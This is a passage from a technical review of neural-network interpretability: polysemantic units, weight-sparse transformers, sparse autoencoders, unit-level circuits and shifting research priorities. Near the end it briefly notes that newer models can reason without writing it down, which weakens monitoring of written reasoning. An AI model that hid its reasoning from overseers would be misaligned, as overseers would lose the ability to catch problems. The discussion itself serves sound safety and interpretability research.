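The extra normalisation also makes it less certain that the units became less mixed. It rescales the whole layer, so it can enlarge a spread-out feature again after the activation function has shrunk it. One researcher checked for this by sorting about a thousand examples for a unit that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the normalisation than before it. The check was informal, unblinded and limited to one unit, but Elhage and colleagues had a similar impression of other units.

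The researchers conclude that the new models probably have some features on single units and others hidden in small activations, where they may be harder to study than in an ordinary model. In a later note, they were more pessimistic about judging units by their strongest activations, especially when the architecture is designed to make those activations clean. The experiment therefore shows that an architecture can make the strongest activations easier to read with almost no loss in performance, but not that the units have fewer meanings overall.

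### Transformers with very few connections

A unit with few connections has less opportunity to mix features. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they zeroed all but the largest weights in each matrix. They started with all the weights and reduced the number allowed over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network.

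The connections could change during training, whereas Jermyn and colleagues fixed those in their sparse layers in advance. A weight set to zero could return if a later update made it large enough.

To compare these sparse models with ordinary dense ones, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of units and channels that kept the loss at 0.15 while everything else was held at its average activation. At the same overall loss on Python code, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many nonzero weights connecting their parts as circuits in the dense models. Removing a circuit from the full model badly damaged performance on its task, which shows that the model depended on it.

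The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit in the first layer is positive after any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. This mechanism suggested that a long list would dilute the average and lead the model to close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

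Small circuits can still contain mixed units. When the team checked the parts of the quotation circuit on all kinds of Python code, only some had exactly one meaning. Its four main components had 41 connections to the rest of the network, only nine of which belonged to the circuit. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little sharing may be useful to any network, or that their models, with thousands of units per layer, were still too narrow. They also chose the circuits they examined by hand for their apparent simplicity.

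Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. This is partly because graphics chips are fastest at multiplying dense blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100, for example, can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks, but only about 60 trillion on its other circuits. Scattered nonzero weights don't fit into dense blocks, so the chip either multiplies many zeros or uses the slower circuits. Many units also stopped responding during training.

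Making the weights sparser in a model of fixed total size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger with a fixed number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions, since those weights could be spread over more units. But the team struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and does not expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

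They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two together with linear maps between their activations. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the maps to make the corresponding change in the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change in another task had a weaker effect.

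*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up by other researchers, looked at weights instead of units. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of dense models.

### Splitting units without adding weights

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) split each unit in a trained layer into two or more, each with a different part of the original's incoming weights. The new units added outgoing weights, so the team removed the smallest weights until the number of nonzero weights was the same as before. They then trained the network further and compared it with an unsplit network that had the same amount of training.

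One of their tasks resembles the one Adler and colleagues studied. The network received 32 on-off inputs in eight groups of four and had to report whether all four inputs in any group were on. With eight hidden units, the original network was correct 78.7% of the time. Splitting each unit in two while keeping each group's inputs together raised accuracy to 99.4%. A random split produced about half that gain, raising accuracy to 88.7%.

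A random split can help because it is more likely to keep one group of inputs together than two. If each input goes to one of the two new units at random, all four inputs of a group stay together with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8, while all eight inputs of two groups stay together with probability 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 1/128. But with only eight original units, there is still a (7/8)⁸ ≈ 34% chance that no new unit receives all four inputs of a given group. This may be why the random split did worse than the informed one.

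On image classification, random splits did about as well as splits based on an estimate of which inputs belong together, and both beat the unsplit networks. In one test on CIFAR-100, a layer of 32 units split four ways matched an ordinary layer with 1.2 times as many nonzero weights. The gains shrank as layers widened, but they shrank less when the number of image classes grew too, as expected if the benefit comes from relieving a shortage of units.

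Kong and colleagues also found that the units' weight vectors became less similar after splitting, which they interpret as less interference. But some of this change is automatic, because two new units from the same original share no inputs, which makes the dot product of their weights zero whatever they represent. The task with known groups provides better evidence, because there the capacity of individual features rose and the split networks recovered the groups more accurately.

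Having more units was not enough by itself, since networks with the same number of units and nonzero weights generally did worse if the new units' inputs could overlap. It is less clear why these sparse layers improved accuracy while those of Jermyn and colleagues raised the loss, because the two experiments used different tasks and ways of choosing connections. Kong and colleagues did not test transformers.

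### Building readable units

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) adds terms to the loss to shape the units directly, as Sheppard and colleagues do with their unified factored organizers. Each feed-forward unit starts with two values between 0 and 1, *a* and *b*, and computes either *ab*, which is high when both are high, or *a*(1 − *b*), which is high when *a* is high and *b* is low. The attention layers use the same operations.

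To make these values decisive, Oskin first penalised the average of *v*(1 − *v*), which is lowest when a value *v* is always close to 0 or 1. For a value with mean μ, this average equals

μ(1 − μ) − variance.

A value that is 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is zero. A value that is always 1 also has zero penalty, although it carries no information. Training often produced such constants, and only 2% of the feed-forward values were both decisive and responsive to the input. A second penalty, on values with too little variance, raised this share to 25% and improved predictions, lowering perplexity from 23.2 to 20.1. Letting each unit learn how far to blend its operation with an ordinary activation function raised the share to 78%, compared with 50% for attention values.

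Oskin reports that the model performs about as well as a conventional one. The results come from one training run of a 125-million-parameter model. The percentages can swing by tens of points between checkpoints because many values lie close to the variance threshold. More importantly, the measure doesn't test for mixing, since a value that is 1 for both cats and cars and 0 for everything else would pass. When Oskin examined which words the feed-forward units make more likely, only 38.7% of the units promoted a category that had a name.

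Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) changed the training algorithm in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*. In forward-forward training, each layer has its own objective, and no error signal passes between layers. Their version also gives each broad class of images its own group of units, which learn to respond strongly to pairs of images from the same class and weakly to pairs from different classes.

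The team trained three such layers on the output of the vision-language model CLIP. To test the units, they had one language model write a one-sentence explanation of the 20 images that activated each unit most strongly, and had two models judge whether each image matched the explanation. About 83% of the images did. But the team had first selected the units whose strongest images were most alike, so a high score is not surprising. They give no score for ordinary units or random directions, and the test ignores weaker activations.

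The algorithm also lowers accuracy when it trains a whole network. The network reached 75.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.9% for ordinary training, and 49.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 65.9%. Tang and colleagues tested the meanings of units only in the layers attached to CLIP, so these figures don't show how much accuracy a network would lose for a given improvement in its units.

### Do clean units help or hurt performance?

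Whether training can produce cleaner units depends partly on which resource is limited. Shi and colleagues define the benefit of superposition by comparing it with the best arrangement of orthogonal directions in a layer of the same width. At a fixed width, sharing units between features can let a network represent more features. Sharing has less of an advantage when the limit is on nonzero weights. One unit that reads four inputs for each of two features needs eight incoming weights, the same number as two separate units that read four inputs each. Kong and colleagues fixed the number of nonzero weights, which is one reason their cleaner networks could do better. On present hardware, however, weights that are zero still use compute, as the weight-sparse transformers show.

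The absolute-value networks of Jermyn and colleagues and the networks that Kong and colleagues split by group are good evidence that cleaner units can improve performance in small tasks. It is less clear that the clean units caused the improvement, because the interventions also changed the networks in other ways. Random splits also helped, which suggests that reducing interference was enough, whether or not a person could name what the resulting units detect. Leavitt and Morcos found that rewarding class selectivity lowered accuracy in image classifiers, but a selective unit can still be mixed, so their result doesn't contradict the others.

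For language models, the evidence leans more towards a trade-off between clean units and performance or efficiency. The models with softmax linear units lost performance until extra normalisation let features spread across units again, and the weight-sparse transformers needed far more computation. Oskin's model shows no obvious loss of performance, but it is small and its units may still be mixed. None of these experiments has produced a language model that is as efficient as an ordinary one and has clean units at both weak and strong activations.

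## What mixed units mean for explaining networks

Researchers who want to explain a current language model have to work with mixed units, because no training method has yet produced an efficient model with clean ones. Many of them have reasoned as follows:

1. An explanation needs parts that each have one meaning.
2. Most units have several meanings.
3. Analysing a trained network can reveal other parts that have only one.
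4. Explanations should therefore use those parts instead of units.

Zhang and Wang make the demand for single meanings precise by requiring distinct concepts to correspond to distinct parts. If a unit responds to both Texas and recipes, we can know that it contributed to an answer without knowing which of the two mattered.

This is a problem for a unit on its own, but an explanation can also take other units into account. Each of the three units that Gurnee and colleagues found for "social security" was ambiguous, but the sum of their activations was not. The input can also resolve the ambiguity. When a question asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the unit for Texas and recipes is presumably responding to Texas. An explanation of one task can therefore use more mixed parts than an explanation that has to hold for every input.

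The claim that most units have several meanings is plausible, but nobody has counted such units, and the count would depend on how one measures mixing. Whether there are better parts for explaining a network than units depends on how well the alternatives work.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The main alternative is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to explain. The SAE rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Each direction, together with its activation, is called a latent.

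Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time one of Anthropic's commercial language models. If **x** is an activation vector of that model, the activation of latent *i* is

fᵢ = max(0, **e**ᵢ · **x** + bᵢ),

and the reconstruction of **x** is

**x**′ = **c** + Σᵢ fᵢ**d**ᵢ.

The vector **e**ᵢ and the offset bᵢ determine when the latent is active, **d**ᵢ is the direction it contributes, and **c** is a constant vector. Training minimises

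L = |**x** − **x**′|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ|**d**ᵢ|,

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, which keeps most latents at zero on any given input. It includes the length of **d**ᵢ because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by making every activation small and every direction long.

The penalty allows an SAE to find directions that a predictive loss leaves undetermined. Suppose the rotated dog feature lies along (0.8, 0.6) and the car feature along (−0.6, 0.8). A picture with only a dog, at value 1, puts the layer at (0.8, 0.6). Two latents along the units' axes can reconstruct this point with activations of 0.8 and 0.6, for a total penalty of 1.4λ. A single latent along the dog direction needs an activation of 1, so its penalty is only λ. But a picture with both a dog and a car, each at value 1, puts the layer at (0.2,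 1.4), where the penalty is 1.6λ for the axis latents and 2λ for the feature latents. The method therefore works best when features seldom occur together.

Templeton and colleagues applied it to the residual stream halfway through the model, training three SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of latents were not active on any of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million in use. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in images as well as text, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text.

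The same group had reported eight months earlier, in 2023, that SAEs could recover monosemantic features from a small one-layer transformer. Bricken and others compared the latents with the model's own units and found the latents easier to interpret. This comparison did much to establish SAEs as a standard tool. But it covered only that small model, and Arora and colleagues point out that later work on circuits stopped using units as a baseline. Researchers therefore often didn't know how much they gained by replacing units with latents.

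### Latents can be mixed too

An SAE needs a fixed number of latents, but nobody knows how many features a layer has. If there are too few latents, the SAE has to combine several features in one latent or leave some features out. If there are too many, it may divide one feature among several narrower latents, which researchers call feature splitting. A "dog" latent might become separate latents for breeds. Each latent may be clear, but the list of features then depends on the size of the SAE as well as on the network.

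Another failure, feature absorption, happens when a latent for a general concept stays inactive on some specific cases and another latent represents the concept instead. This can lower the loss. Suppose that "animal" and "dog" have orthogonal directions of length one, and that every dog is an animal. The layer's activation for a picture of a dog is then the sum of the two directions, which has length 1.41. Separate latents for "animal" and "dog" would both be active, giving a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If the dog latent points along the sum instead, it can reconstruct this activation alone with a penalty of 1.41λ.

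The result is an "animal" latent that is active for every animal except dogs, and a "dog" latent that represents both "dog" and "animal". Anyone who used the "animal" latent as an animal detector would miss every dog. A random sample of the inputs that activate it most strongly would not reveal the gap, because they would all show animals.

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* treats such mixing as a predictable result of the training data. It describes an SAE by its rate (the average number of active latents), its distortion (the average squared reconstruction error) and its polysemanticity. If cᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between latent *i* and the true direction of feature *j*, the polysemanticity of *m* latents is

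P = (1/*m*) Σᵢ (1 − maxⱼ cᵢⱼ²).

This is zero if every latent lies along a single feature. A latent midway between two orthogonal features has a similarity of 0.71 with each, so it contributes 0.5.

Suppose cups and saucers appear together in 10% of pictures, and each appears alone in another 2%. An SAE has room for one more latent, and each missing feature adds 1 to the squared error.

| What the latent represents | Rate | Distortion | Total |
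|---|---|---|---|
| Cups | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| A cup and a saucer together | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The combined latent is active less often and leaves a third of the error. According to the paper, the sum of rate and distortion for clean latents equals the average number of features present, here 0.24, if feature directions are orthogonal and a few other simplifying assumptions hold. A clean SAE can therefore lower its distortion only by raising its rate by the same amount, but a combined latent can avoid this trade-off. In one simulation, an SAE started with nearly clean latents, and training rotated them into mixtures as it reduced the error.

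Units therefore tend to combine different features than latents do. In toy models of superposition, features share a unit because they rarely occur together, such as cats and cars, whereas latents combine features that often occur together. A latent for cups and saucers looks sensible, so a researcher could easily overlook that it doesn't distinguish the two.

The paper also examines how a valid measure of polysemanticity would have to change with rate and distortion. It then tests existing measures on SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2 models. No widely used measure clearly passed, and scores based on explanations from a language model did worse than much simpler measures.

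### Problems that average scores hide

Zhang and Wang looked for mixing among the latents that account for most of an SAE's activity. In SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten most frequently active latents supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on each input.

In Zhang and Wang's ranking test, the quarter of latents with the largest share of activation scored lower than the rest in 65.2% of the individual SAEs. The gap was about 5 to 6 percentage points for two common designs that keep only a fixed number of latents active, either on each input or on average. Two other designs showed no significant gap. The language model that did the judging could have introduced a bias, but Zhang and Wang found a similar pattern without a judge in 210 SAEs trained on artificial data with known features.

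They also found many latents with nearly the same direction, especially among the most active ones. In some pairs, the two latents are active in different contexts, a failure they call feature sharding. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent was active on the word "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first was active 316 times in a sample and the second 57 times, but the two were active together only seven times. Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74.

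To test whether the two latents have similar effects, Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations at positions where neither was active. Both additions made the token "aim" more likely, raising its logit by 0.56 and 0.61 on average. An explanation based on when the latents are active would describe two different things, although they contribute much the same thing to the model.

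Shi and colleagues describe nearly random SAEs, from Korznikov and others, that scored close to fully trained ones. A good score on those evaluations is therefore weak evidence that training found directions the network itself uses, though this doesn't show that trained latents are arbitrary. An SAE needs a nearly random SAE as a control, just as a unit needs random directions as a control.

### A circuit made of units

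These failures are a reason to reexamine individual units. Arora and colleagues tested them on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model receives the beginning of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and must predict "have" rather than "has". Each sentence has a counterpart whose subject differs in number.

The team used four sentence templates, with 300 pairs to find a circuit for each and 40 held-out pairs to test it. They scored the model by the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. To test a circuit, they kept its units and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. If *m* is the average score, then

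faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(nothing)),

where *m*(nothing) is the score with every unit replaced. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. They also replaced only the circuit and computed the same fraction, which they call completeness. It should be 0, because otherwise units outside the circuit can also do the task.

Suppose the full model scores 4 and the model with every unit replaced scores 0. If the circuit alone scores 3.8 and the remaining units score 0.2, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

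In earlier comparisons, researchers had treated each coordinate of a multilayer perceptron's output as a unit. Arora and colleagues instead used the hidden activations, the values just before the perceptron's last matrix, and got circuits about 100 times smaller. Unlike the outputs, the hidden activations have a privileged basis. Each hidden unit adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the output, and that vector generally has nonzero values in thousands of coordinates. Preserving the effect of just five hidden units that a task depends on could therefore require keeping most of the output coordinates.

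When units were chosen with integrated gradients, the standard method, SAE latents still gave somewhat smaller circuits. Integrated gradients changes a unit's activation step by step from its value on the counterpart sentence to its value on the original. It averages the slope of the model's score over the steps and multiplies that average by the total change in activation. The method is slow and can be inaccurate in deep models.

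The team replaced it with relevance patching, or RelP, which treats each nonlinearity as multiplication by a constant, fixed at its value for the current input. Llama's perceptrons use the function *x*s(*x*), where s is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. At *x* = 1, s is 0.73, so the output is also 0.73. The function's slope there is 0.93, so multiplying the input by the slope would attribute 0.93 to the input, which is more than the whole output. Holding s fixed attributes 0.73, which equals the output. RelP needs one backward pass through the model, compared with ten for integrated gradients in this study.

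With RelP, about 200 units, out of about 459,000 in the model, were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap between units and latents closed. Unlike weight-sparse transformers, the model was not specially trained to have small circuits. Hidden activations also gave small circuits when the team chose units without using the counterpart sentences. Tests on two Gemma 2 models also supported the conclusions.

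However, a list of 200 units isn't yet an explanation. The test replaced only units in the multilayer perceptrons, so the attention layers kept working. The circuit's connections were also far less sparse than its units. Starting from 1,000 units, the team needed tens of thousands of connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

They came closer to an explanation in a second experiment. A version of Llama had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and RelP picked out 257 units. The team chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state, and changing any group except "state" could change the model's top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" unit made the model answer with the state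 instead of its capital. These effects are causal, but the tidy groups depend partly on the team's choice of 23 units out of 257.

### Small circuits do not require clean units

A task's circuit is sparse if it uses few units, whether or not those units are monosemantic. Suppose four tasks use the unit pairs AB, BC, CD and DA. Each circuit has only two units, but every unit serves two tasks.

The same can happen on a larger scale. If Llama performed 10,000 tasks and the circuit for each used 200 units, the circuits would contain 2 million units in total, counting repeats. Llama has 459,000 units, so the average unit would belong to more than four circuits.

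Tests on a narrow task can't detect this kind of sharing. A unit that responds to plural nouns and to Python code would seem to respond only to plural nouns in the agreement experiment, because none of the sentences contains Python. The descriptions of the units in the Dallas circuit suggest that some respond to more than their group names cover. One unit in the "Dallas" group responds primarily to Houston, and the description of one in the "say Austin" group mentions words ending in "un".

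*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tests circuits for two further properties, consistency and specificity. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across examples of a task, and specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit does. The study covered five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples, the researchers selected the 10% of parts with the highest attribution. They defined a task's circuit as the parts selected in at least half of the examples.

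| Parts | Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole perceptron blocks | 78–89% | 0.7–5.4 percentage points |
| Single units | 4–5% | 27–29 percentage points |

The ranges cover two attribution methods, RelP and a version of integrated gradients. Circuits of large parts were consistent but hardly specific, because most tasks depend on the same perceptron blocks, whereas circuits of units were specific but inconsistent. The exception was a task that required identifying the right name in a sentence, where removing the circuit of units didn't change accuracy.

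Neither result measures how mixed the units are. Consistency could be low even if every unit were clean, since a clean unit for Texas should appear only in questions that involve Texas. A unit shared by addition and French text would look specific in a comparison of six tasks that includes no French. The low consistency is still a problem for anyone who wants a single circuit that describes a whole task. The circuit also depends on the method used to find it. RelP and the other method produced circuits for the same task that had only 16% of their combined units in common.

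SAE latents didn't solve this problem in Gemma-2-2B, the only model in which Li and Subramani tested them. Circuits of latents were only slightly more consistent than circuits of units, and about equally specific. The extra loss was 28.3% of the model's original accuracy for latents and 29.7% for units.

### What a claim about a unit or latent must show

Many disagreements about units and latents arise because researchers make claims of different strengths. Shi and colleagues grade such claims on a scale that runs from the presence of a feature in a layer to an explanation of the network's computation. For a single unit or latent, the main steps could look like this:

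| Claim | Evidence it needs | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The layer contains the concept | A classifier can read the concept from the layer's activations on new inputs | The network may ignore it |
| The unit tracks the concept | The unit is active when the concept is present and inactive otherwise, including at weak activations | The test inputs may lack a rare second meaning |
| The unit can affect behaviour | Changing its activation changes the output as the description predicts | The change may be larger than any that occurs naturally |
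| The network uses the unit for the concept | Switching it off on ordinary inputs harms behaviour that depends on the concept, and does so more than switching off similar units or testing unrelated inputs | Other units may take over, which hides its role |
| The explanation accounts for the computation | The named parts and connections predict the results of new interventions | The explanation may cover only one task |

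Information can be decodable from a unit even if the network doesn't use it at all. A unit that records a photograph's brightness but has no outgoing weights would pass any decoding test for brightness, yet it has no effect on the output. Changing a unit's activation can also produce effects that the unit doesn't normally have. If a unit's activation never exceeds 1, setting it to 10 may trigger behaviour that plays no part in the network's ordinary computation. The experiment with "the" and "whose" has the same limit, because Zhang and Wang added the directions where neither latent was active.

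Templeton and colleagues aimed for the middle of this scale. They chose latents with straightforward interpretations and tested whether the concept was reliably present when the latent was active, and whether changing the latent changed the model's behaviour accordingly. For the first test, Claude 3 Opus rated passages from 0 (irrelevant to the description) to 3 (a clean match). Because of how the latents were chosen, the ratings don't describe a typical latent. The researchers also acknowledge that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether latents capture the model's computations.

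Sparse autoencoders have an additional difficulty when the goal is to explain a whole layer. A reconstruction that explains 65% of the variance leaves out 35%, and the network may be using part of what is missing. Units have the advantage of leaving nothing out, because together they make up the whole layer, but a complete list of hundreds of thousands of units is too long for anyone to understand without a further summary.

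### What researchers study now

Some researchers have returned to studying individual units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the company Goodfire and helped write *Zoom In*, calls the essay a working hypothesis. According to the essay, almost none of the units in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in model size or training data.

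This is hard to reconcile with the results of Zimmermann and colleagues, who tested nine models with people and found none with more readable units than InceptionV1. But they sampled units from many layers, while Cammarata's figure is for the last layer. "Easily interpretable" may also be a looser standard than having a single meaning.

The essay also contains a new explanation of the cat-and-car unit. According to *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026), a summary of a magazine article about the essay, Cammarata now thinks the unit responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. If so, it should also respond to V shapes in other things, and much less to cats and cars photographed with no V visible. A shared shape would make the unit far less puzzling, but it doesn't obviously explain the whiskers and furry legs in the optimised images.

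In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make a technical case that units in language models are sparse, easy to describe briefly and predictable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) explains how Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity. In a Qwen model that sends each token to a few groups of units called experts, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 units in the chosen experts, and the loss rose by only 2.9%.

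That result came from one model, so inneratom-ai measured how many units each of 23 open models needs to keep the rise in loss to the same small amount. The share of units needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of units rose about twentyfold. So although larger models are relatively sparser, an explanation of a single prediction may have to cover more units.

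Sparse activity doesn't show that units have one meaning either, since a unit that responds only to two rare things is seldom active. Cammarata claims that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. A pole is one sign of a unit's activation, so a unit that can be positive or negative has two. A unit with one main job can still have other meanings. For example, Tigges and colleagues describe a unit for Colorado that also has a rare "Tornado" mode. Under the response definition, that unit could still be polysemantic, even though "Colorado" would describe it well most of the time.

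Other researchers doubt that these findings change much. According to the summary of the magazine article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody knows whether the methods work on models with non-public architectures, but expects that at least some of the work will transfer. Sheppard and colleagues object that even readable units wouldn't show that a network has learned good representations, because interpretability research mostly describes representations without judging their quality.

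Two large research teams have stopped making a complete explanation of networks their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make AI safe. Anthropic's team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

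Lindsey's reasons mostly concern what safety work needs now. Reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems, because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Investigators also need to find out why a model misbehaved, which often depends on what was happening inside it at the time. Both tasks require reliable evidence about particular concepts, but not a complete list of a network's features.

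Units that are somewhat mixed can still be useful for detecting harmful text and steering models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected units in open models by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. They identified these contributions with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at intermediate layers. The selected units generally detected harmful text better than searches based on keywords or similarity, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The units also steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

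Even a rare second meaning can make a unit unreliable for detecting rare events. If, in every 10,000 passages, a unit responds to one dangerous request and to ten passages on an unrelated topic, ten of its 11 alarms will be false. A classifier trained on labelled examples can learn to ignore the unrelated topic by using other units as well.
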